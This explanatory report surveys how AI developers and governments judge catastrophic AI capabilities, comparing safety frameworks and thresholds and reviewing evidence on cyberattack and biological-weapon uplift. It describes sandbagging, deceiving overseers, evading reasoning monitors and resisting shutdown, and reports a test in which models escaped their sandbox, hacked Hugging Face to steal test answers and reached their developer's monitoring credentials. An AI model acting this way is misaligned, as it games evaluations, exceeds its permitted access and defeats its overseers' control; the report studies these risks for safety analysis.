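# Which AI capabilities pose catastrophic or existential risk, and how to judge them by type

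## What does it mean to say that an AI capability poses catastrophic risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising images, writing text or planning a route. Developers build most current systems by feeding large amounts of data to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers until the network performs well. This one method has produced systems that make pictures, drive cars, predict the shapes of proteins and break into computers, but few people fear all of these equally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that this model needed stronger safeguards. Image generators rarely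 raise that sort of concern, although much of the underlying mathematics is the same.

A capability is something an AI system can do when used competently, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A chatbot that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium has that capability even if its developer has trained it to refuse, because a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks, testers therefore use versions of a model that almost never refuse. They also treat any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

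*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies capabilities as hazards, a safety engineering term for potential sources of harm. A hazard does no damage until an event triggers it. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. People could instead use the same model only for medical research.

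Four more terms describe kinds of system. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as predicting protein shapes, which Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to do. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks. The large language model behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, write a program and answer a chemistry question. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. A coding agent receives a report of a fault, searches the program for the cause, changes the code and runs tests until the fault is gone. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, has trained parameters, or "weights" (the numbers adjusted during training), that anyone can download, run and modify. The labels overlap. Llama is both general-purpose and open-weight, and a programmer can make it an agent by connecting it to a web browser.

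### How large is "catastrophic"?

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Laws and company policies define "very large" with numbers that differ widely. They mostly address sudden harm, such as an attack, but Chin also counts a gradual loss of control over AI.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack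 or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers only general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so a narrow system falls outside the definition no matter how much harm it causes.

The harm must also come from a single incident. One autonomous cyberattack that cuts the power to hospitals and kills 51 patients meets the definition, but a thousand accidents that kill one person each do not.

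OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar than California's law. Under the framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times for money lost. An attack that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under the law and still fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI chose the high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other policies.

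OpenAI uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, uses figures close to California's (more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses) and acknowledges that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. But the higher figures in the *Preparedness Framework* may not last. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August that this framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

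Researchers often set a higher threshold. Chin means harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, including people whose lives are disrupted as well as those who die. These numbers are not derived from a theory. For example, a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as 100 deaths, and legislators later settled on 50. People may therefore disagree about whether a capability is "catastrophic" even when they agree about what it could do.

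Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. An existential catastrophe is therefore one from which humanity could not recover. Grey and Segerie cite the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Both were catastrophes by any of the definitions above, but humanity recovered from them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, since a dystopian society that nobody could ever overturn would also qualify. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. This fits Chin's broad definition but not quite California's, because a permanent loss could happen without any single incident.

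### Four routes to catastrophe

**Misuse** is harm that a person intends and an AI helps to cause, and it can happen even when the system works as designed. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people by releasing nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The fear is that such groups have mostly lacked the skill to achieve their aims, and that AI could supply it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they argue that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude. How much AI adds to the risk depends largely on whether attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. OpenAI notes, for example, that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment besides knowledge, and a chatbot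 cannot provide those.

**Loss of control** is harm from an AI acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot correct or stop it. If a system pursues the wrong goal and an engineer switches it off, the operators have kept control. In a small real case in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to stay beyond its operators' control for long enough, and command enough resources, to do vast damage. Safeguards against misuse, such as vetting customers and training a model to refuse harmful requests, can stop a malicious user but do little about a model that causes harm unprompted. For that case, OpenAI lists measures such as close oversight of the model's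 actions and tight limits on its permissions.

**Accidents** are failures that involve no malice or misaligned goal. In Chin's terms, the system fails at something people want, whereas a dangerous capability means it succeeds at something they do not want. Most accidents stay small. Grey and Segerie, for example, class self-driving car crashes as individual and local harms. A failure becomes catastrophic only if it hits something very large or spreads. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in unforeseen ways even when each part seems to work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI developers to the organisations behind Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle, and warn that a developer could accidentally leak a dangerous model. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something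 that makes every other risk worse rather than as a separate category, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups unreliable systems and loss of control under "malfunctions".

**Slow social damage** builds up as many people and institutions come to rely on AI, even if no single system misbehaves. Grey and Segerie include concentration of power, mass unemployment, generated content that makes truth hard to tell from fiction, and growing dependence on machines for thinking. One harm can also cause another. Chin gives the example of automation causing unemployment, which then causes political instability. Some researchers think this kind of damage could end in an existential catastrophe. It is also the hardest kind to attribute to a particular capability, and California's definition excludes it because it doesn't occur in a single incident.

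Misuse can lead to loss of control. A person might deliberately release an agent that then escapes everyone's control, including their own.

### Direct and indirect contributions

A capability contributes directly to a catastrophe when its use does the harm, as when a model exploits security flaws to shut down a power grid. It contributes indirectly when it speeds up another capability that does the harm. The clearest example is the ability to accelerate AI research. Writing better training code kills no one by itself, but OpenAI tracks this ability as closely as it tracks help with biological weapons, reasoning that a large acceleration could produce new dangers faster than its staff could identify and contain them. It would consider the ability critical if, for instance, a model cut the time needed for a new generation of AI to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept up that pace for several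 months.

Some capabilities add to risk indirectly, by weakening safeguards. "Sandbagging", in which a model performs differently on safety tests than in real use, could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

Nearly any advance in AI helps some other advance a little, so showing that an advance contributes indirectly to a dangerous capability proves almost nothing. The size of the contribution is harder to measure, because it depends on how much sooner the dangerous capability arrives and what people would have done with the extra time. A technique that brings a dangerous model forward by a week adds a week of exposure and leaves the world a week less to prepare. The case against the technique is far more serious if it brings the model forward by five years.

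### Marginal risk

The same demand for quantity applies to direct contributions. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. For each route to a bad outcome, one takes the probability the system adds and multiplies it by the severity of the outcome. The total is the sum over all routes:

Marginal risk = Σ (probability with the system − probability without it) × severity

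A term in this sum can be negative. A model that finds security flaws helps both the attackers who exploit them and the defenders who repair them. If the defenders gain more, the model lowers the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

SB 53 contains a version of the idea, since it excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. The difficulty is choosing what to compare a model with. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By that measure, the tenth model to offer dangerous help is rated as badly as the first, even though it adds very little to what the nine models already on the market provide. Comparing each release with existing models accurately measures what that release adds, but if every developer relies on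 this comparison, many small additions can amount to a large increase that no one has counted. OpenAI allows itself a limited form of this comparison, which it calls "marginal risk". If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

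The formula also puts very different harms on one scale. The numbers in the table below are invented. System A is a consumer product that occasionally kills a user. System B harms nobody in an ordinary year, but slightly raises the chance of human extinction in two ways.

| Invented system | Route | Added probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
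| A | Accident | 1 in 10,000 for each of 8 million users | 1 | 800 |
| B | Misuse | 6 in 100 million | 8 billion | 480 |
| B | Loss of control | 4 in 100 million | 8 billion | 320 |

Both systems have an expected toll of 800 deaths a year, so they are equally bad by that measure. Many people still consider System B worse, mainly because nobody could recover from what it might do. After the first deaths from System A, investigators can look for the cause, courts can award damages and engineers can fix the product, so next year's toll may well be lower. If System B caused extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. Grey and Segerie report that this irreversibility leads some researchers to argue for work on preventing improbable disasters alongside work on present harms. The figure of eight billion in the severity column includes only people now alive, so anyone who thinks the loss of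 all later generations also matters will consider System B far worse than System A.

The opposing case is that the probability for System B is a guess that can't be checked. A few years of death records would show whether 800 is right for System A, but no such record can exist for System B. If the guess is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the expected toll could be anywhere from 80 to 8,000. Chin, who takes catastrophic risks seriously, complains that writers mostly describe them vaguely, without the concrete steps that would lead from today's systems to disaster. Without those steps, almost any capability will look alarming if the possible harm is severe enough, however improbable that harm is.

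## What tests do developers and governments use to sort capabilities?

A developer cannot prepare for every capability that might contribute to enormous harm, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to test and guard against. Several AI companies have written such rules into safety frameworks, policies that name the capabilities a company considers dangerous and set capability thresholds for them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but regulators now rely on them. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under both California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

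### OpenAI's five criteria

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI focuses most on capabilities whose risks meet five criteria, based partly on an earlier framework from Meta. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI explains a few of its exclusions but doesn't give an example of a risk that fails each criterion, so the everyday cases here are only illustrations.

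A risk is *plausible* if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Help with biological weapons meets this standard because a model could teach a person with basic training to grow a known pathogen, which the person could then release, killing people. Nobody has described how playing chess better than any human would kill thousands of people, so that capability does not qualify.

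To be *measurable*, a capability needs tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. Biology meets this criterion too. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Nuclear weapons don't meet it because the expertise needed to build one is classified, and OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A capability can therefore be left off the list because a company cannot test it properly, however bad the harm would be.

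OpenAI counts harm as *severe* only if it meets the high threshold for deaths, injuries and economic damage described earlier. A model that let an expert design a new pathogen would easily meet that threshold, since OpenAI thinks such a pathogen could kill millions. Advice on picking locks would not, although it could help many burglars. OpenAI also thinks that persuasion does not meet it, but other organisations disagree.

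An outcome is *net new* if people could not already bring it about without frontier AI (the most advanced models), using tools such as those available in 2021. The comparison covers the scale of the outcome, who causes it and what it costs. Governments could break into well-defended computer systems long before ChatGPT, but a small gang able to do so thousands of times a week would be new. Helping someone repeat a published method for exploiting a known software flaw would not be net new, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts such help in its lowest tier for cyberattacks.

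Finally, the harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. The release of a contagious pathogen meets both conditions. OpenAI includes AI self-improvement because its effects might be impossible to undo. Job losses from automation would ordinarily meet neither condition, because they would build up over years in which governments could respond. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who critiques the policy at length in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts part of the reasoning behind this criterion, agreeing that society's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out.

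A capability must meet all five criteria, so failing on measurability excludes it just as surely as failing on severity.

### Tracked and research categories

Three capabilities passed, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one.

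| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
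| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or a lasting fivefold speed-up |

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

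All three categories require strong security against theft of the model, but the other safeguards differ. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have protections against malicious users in place before release. Only cybersecurity requires OpenAI to guard against the model itself pursuing the wrong ends, and only when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Mowshowitz finds this odd, since OpenAI acknowledges that several categories carry that danger. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI could sell access to a model rated High for self-improvement with no added protection except security.

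To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests with passing scores set in advance. It can follow these with "deep dives", in which, for example, experts try to get dangerous help from the model or outside evaluators run laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot show that it has. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

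Capabilities that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm go on a second list, the Research Categories. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown;
- sandbagging on safety tests, as described earlier;
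- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety software;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI puts a capability here if researchers cannot yet measure it rigorously, or if it does no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards that contain the tracked risks. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities but sets no High or Critical level for them. Some still affect what OpenAI must do. For example, if a model reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI's safeguards must withstand any ability to undermine them that the company has found in the model.

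Mowshowitz accepts OpenAI's demotion of nuclear weapons but objects to its demotion of autonomy and replication, arguing that the need for more research doesn't make a risk smaller. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to judge qualitatively where no good test exists, and to treat a suspected High capability as High. This seems reasonable, because OpenAI already uses judgement and caution when test results in its tracked categories are unclear.

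### The 2026 rewrite

When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the document dates back to 2023.

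One weakness of OpenAI's framework is that it ties most safeguards to a model's release. When an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company wants the revised framework to connect the safeguards for training with those for release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers tests of its November models, uses the same three tracked categories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity.

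The delay matters because the April 2025 text does not specify safeguards for a Critical model. It commits OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate ones. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out its response. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, and in September it released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Those protections may well be good, but outsiders cannot use the published framework to check whether they are adequate.

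### Other lists

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks, meaning risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely through society. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must address all four, even if one is hard to measure, and also look for others.

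OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks. It sets three tiers for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons, and the upper two in each closely match High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*. It sets another three for loss of control. A model in the lowest of these tiers can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only when a tester strongly prompts it to. A model in the middle tier roughly equals an expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the highest tier, the model outperforms the best experts, and its overseers can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading their control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

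Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and models that might interfere with human control.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI research but none for cyber operations, which it listed as something to investigate. Version 3, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

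China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, includes principles for grading risk. The 2025 edition based the grade on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Under that approach, the same model could receive a higher grade in a power station than in a video game. OpenAI's thresholds instead depend on what the model can do.

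All these documents let developers build a dangerous capability if they manage it properly. In December 2026, Microsoft called for considering legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. A legal limit could also bind developers that have never written a framework.

| Capability or risk | OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | EU code (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
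|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes, with tiers | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Yes, but still under study | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Yes, with tiers | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Not a separate risk | Yes |
| Loss of control | Research, under several headings | Yes, with exploratory tiers | Yes | Yes |
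| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Yes, without tiers | Yes | Yes |

The lists agree on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They disagree most sharply about persuasion.

### Does persuasion belong on the list?

OpenAI's original 2023 framework included persuasion, which Mowshowitz considered one of its strengths. The High level for persuasion was roughly the skill of a person who could change the direction of a country. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, without even making it a Research Category.

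OpenAI's reasons were that the harms did not fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's other ways of dealing with them: rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also supported state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

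Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI is thinking of today's persuasion, which is mundane and reversible. A much more persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, or that they should not stop it, so a harm that was reversible in theory would never be reversed. Such a model might even persuade its testers that it was not especially persuasive. Society could hardly organise a response if the people needed for it were among those persuaded.

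Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm, which is about scale, so the two sides are partly arguing about different criteria. Reversibility matters only if persuasion can cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, for example by helping someone seize control of a country, in which case it becomes the main issue.

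By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition put its research on manipulation by generative AI into practice. The definition partly answers OpenAI's concern about severity, because it excludes ordinary advertising and campaigning.

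OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation again. The company wrote the document to meet legal obligations, and the EU code names this risk, so its inclusion does not show that OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. It sets no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

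That argument has some force for influence operations. A propaganda campaign depends on fake accounts, an audience and the response of rival campaigns, and a test before release includes none of these. Monitoring can catch the campaign itself. The argument is weaker for Mowshowitz's concern, because a model that can talk its overseers out of acting would be dangerous even before its release.

OpenAI's reasons also explain its decision not to make persuasion a Tracked Category better than its decision not to make it a Research Category. Research Categories are for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but might cause severe harm later. To exclude persuasion from these too, OpenAI has to believe that even a far more persuasive model would be very unlikely to cause severe harm, and it has published little evidence or argument for this.

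### Unknown dangers and small steps

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the criteria assume people can list the dangers in advance and match each one with a test and a safeguard. This might work for systems that do only what their developers could foresee, but a system more intelligent than its developers could find a way to cause harm that they had not considered. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category of danger. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI adds a danger after learning about it, which may be too late.

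The best reply is that nobody can build a test for a danger without some idea of what it is. If a company did not have to identify a causal path to harm, it could justify restricting almost anything, and it would spread its attention too thinly to help. Some safeguards also work against dangers that nobody has identified. For example, overseers who keep a model off the internet and can stop it quickly do not need to predict exactly what it would try.

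The Hugging Face breach does not clearly support Mowshowitz's objection, because OpenAI had foreseen something similar. In April 2025 it warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the barriers meant to contain it. OpenAI still failed to prevent the breach, so better foresight would not have been enough without better monitoring. Even so, Mowshowitz's objection becomes more serious as models improve. A company can respond to it by limiting what any very capable model can access, while still tracking the dangers it understands.

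Another objection is that the "net new" criterion could let small additions accumulate, as described earlier for marginal risk. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology prevents the simplest version of this problem, because successive improvements count together.

The protection has limits. OpenAI measures self-improvement against a 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz calculates that with a 2021 baseline, its models would already have been close to the High threshold in spring 2025, so the later baseline leaves out several years of progress. The fivefold speed-up in the Critical threshold counts only after it has lasted several months. By then, Mowshowitz estimates, the company would have gone through at least three model generations and probably four. OpenAI has an earlier warning sign, the appearance of a superhuman research agent, but Mowshowitz thinks even this would come too late.

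Small steps can also add up across companies, since OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival's reckless release. Mowshowitz sees the sense in this but worries that two companies could each call the other reckless. Mowshowitz suggests that a trusted third party confirm that the company relaxing its rules has a model no more capable than its rival's, and has all of the rival's protections and more.

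### Who checks the companies?

In most of these frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model is safe enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Employees can report violations. OpenAI also provides for outside testing, but only if it decides a release needs deeper scrutiny and if suitable testers are available.

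The people doing this work also answer to the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can do little to check who is right, even though the framework depends on someone doing the assessments.

Companies have a real argument for assessing themselves, since they know their models best and can test versions that would be too dangerous to share. A compromise is to bring in outside assessors. In November 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a role inside the company examining its models and safeguards, as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish their own findings within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement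 makes it harder for OpenAI to overlook bad results, but it does not give the assessors the power to stop a release.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the frameworks themselves. Its paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures kill people. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect shortcomings that even the leading companies share.

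The researchers found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specific capabilities at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. SaferAI chose the criteria and graded what companies had written, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. A company could also write an excellent framework and ignore it. Several companies have changed their policies since the assessment. But the lack of a numerical risk limit is hard to excuse as poor drafting, because without one a company can conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in OpenAI's phrase, and nobody else can show that it is wrong.

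## Which capabilities meet these tests, and on what evidence?

Most of the lists share four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and loss of control. Developers have the most direct evidence about cyberattacks, because they can let a model attack a real program and see whether it gets in. Nobody can safely test for a pandemic this way, so the evidence on biology comes from exam questions and laboratory exercises.

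### Cyberattacks

Power companies, hospitals and banks depend on software, and nearly all software contains flaws that its makers have not found. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the makers have had no days to repair it. An attacker uses it by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing exploits for well-protected systems has usually required scarce experts. A model that did this work cheaply could let a small group attack many essential services faster than their owners could repair them. People would then die because, for example, heating failed in winter or intensive care equipment stopped working.

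In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that its model Astra might be Critical, and by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was its first model at that level. A Critical model can break into many well-protected critical systems through zero-days, or carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal, without human help.

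Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. Human experts then directed it at a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system. Astra found zero-days in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file.

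These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in difficult targets. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, since OpenAI described expert tests on only one browser and one operating system. The inference is still reasonable, because companies spend heavily on protecting such software and critical services often run on it. But causing a catastrophe takes more than breaking in. To cut off a city's electricity for weeks, an attacker must also reach the right machines, understand the equipment they control, and keep engineers from restoring it. OpenAI's announcement did not describe any test of such abilities.

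The Critical rating also concerns Astra's full capabilities, and most users can access only some of them. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra fails to refuse.

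### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, the company had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown vulnerability (a zero-day) in software connected to it and used that to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, broke into its systems, and took the solutions from a database.

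OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the models broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

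Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it before they knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity separately. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype, which it had never planned to release.

The incident is better evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark score, because the models got into a company's working systems without seeing the source code and without a tester preparing the route. It is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had asked them to pursue difficult attacks and had removed protections that it says would have prevented the breach. The damage was also far below all the thresholds for catastrophe described earlier. Nobody died, and the company's capable security team contained the attack, though a small hospital might have fared worse.

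So far, criminals seem to benefit from AI in less dramatic ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that attackers can work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources, rather than that AI will develop new exploits at scale. This could cause a great deal of harm without any single catastrophic attack. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly organisations install security fixes. A browser maker can update millions of computers in days, but a power company may have to wait until it can shut down the equipment.

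### Biological and chemical weapons

A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so a single successful release could cause a catastrophe. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so an attacker would need to make and disperse a great deal of material to kill on the same scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It meets the second if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 with a new weapon. These thresholds resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology.

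Language models have done very well on written tests. For the *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories and tried to make the answers hard to find online. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, answered 43.8% correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. These scores would be alarming if an attacker lacked only the ability to answer such questions.

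But making a weapon is a sequence of physical steps, and good advice on each one does not ensure that a novice can complete them all. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice with a chatbot has an 80% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent and the novice gets one attempt at each, the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Some of the skill comes from practice. An experienced technician may notice that a culture looks wrong before being able to explain why, while a novice may not know what to photograph or ask the chatbot about.

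By the same arithmetic, if the novice can recognise each failure and retry that step once, the chance of success at each step rises to 96%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 66%. A model that can diagnose a failed procedure may therefore be much more dangerous than one that only recites instructions. Researchers have to test in a laboratory whether novices can use such help.

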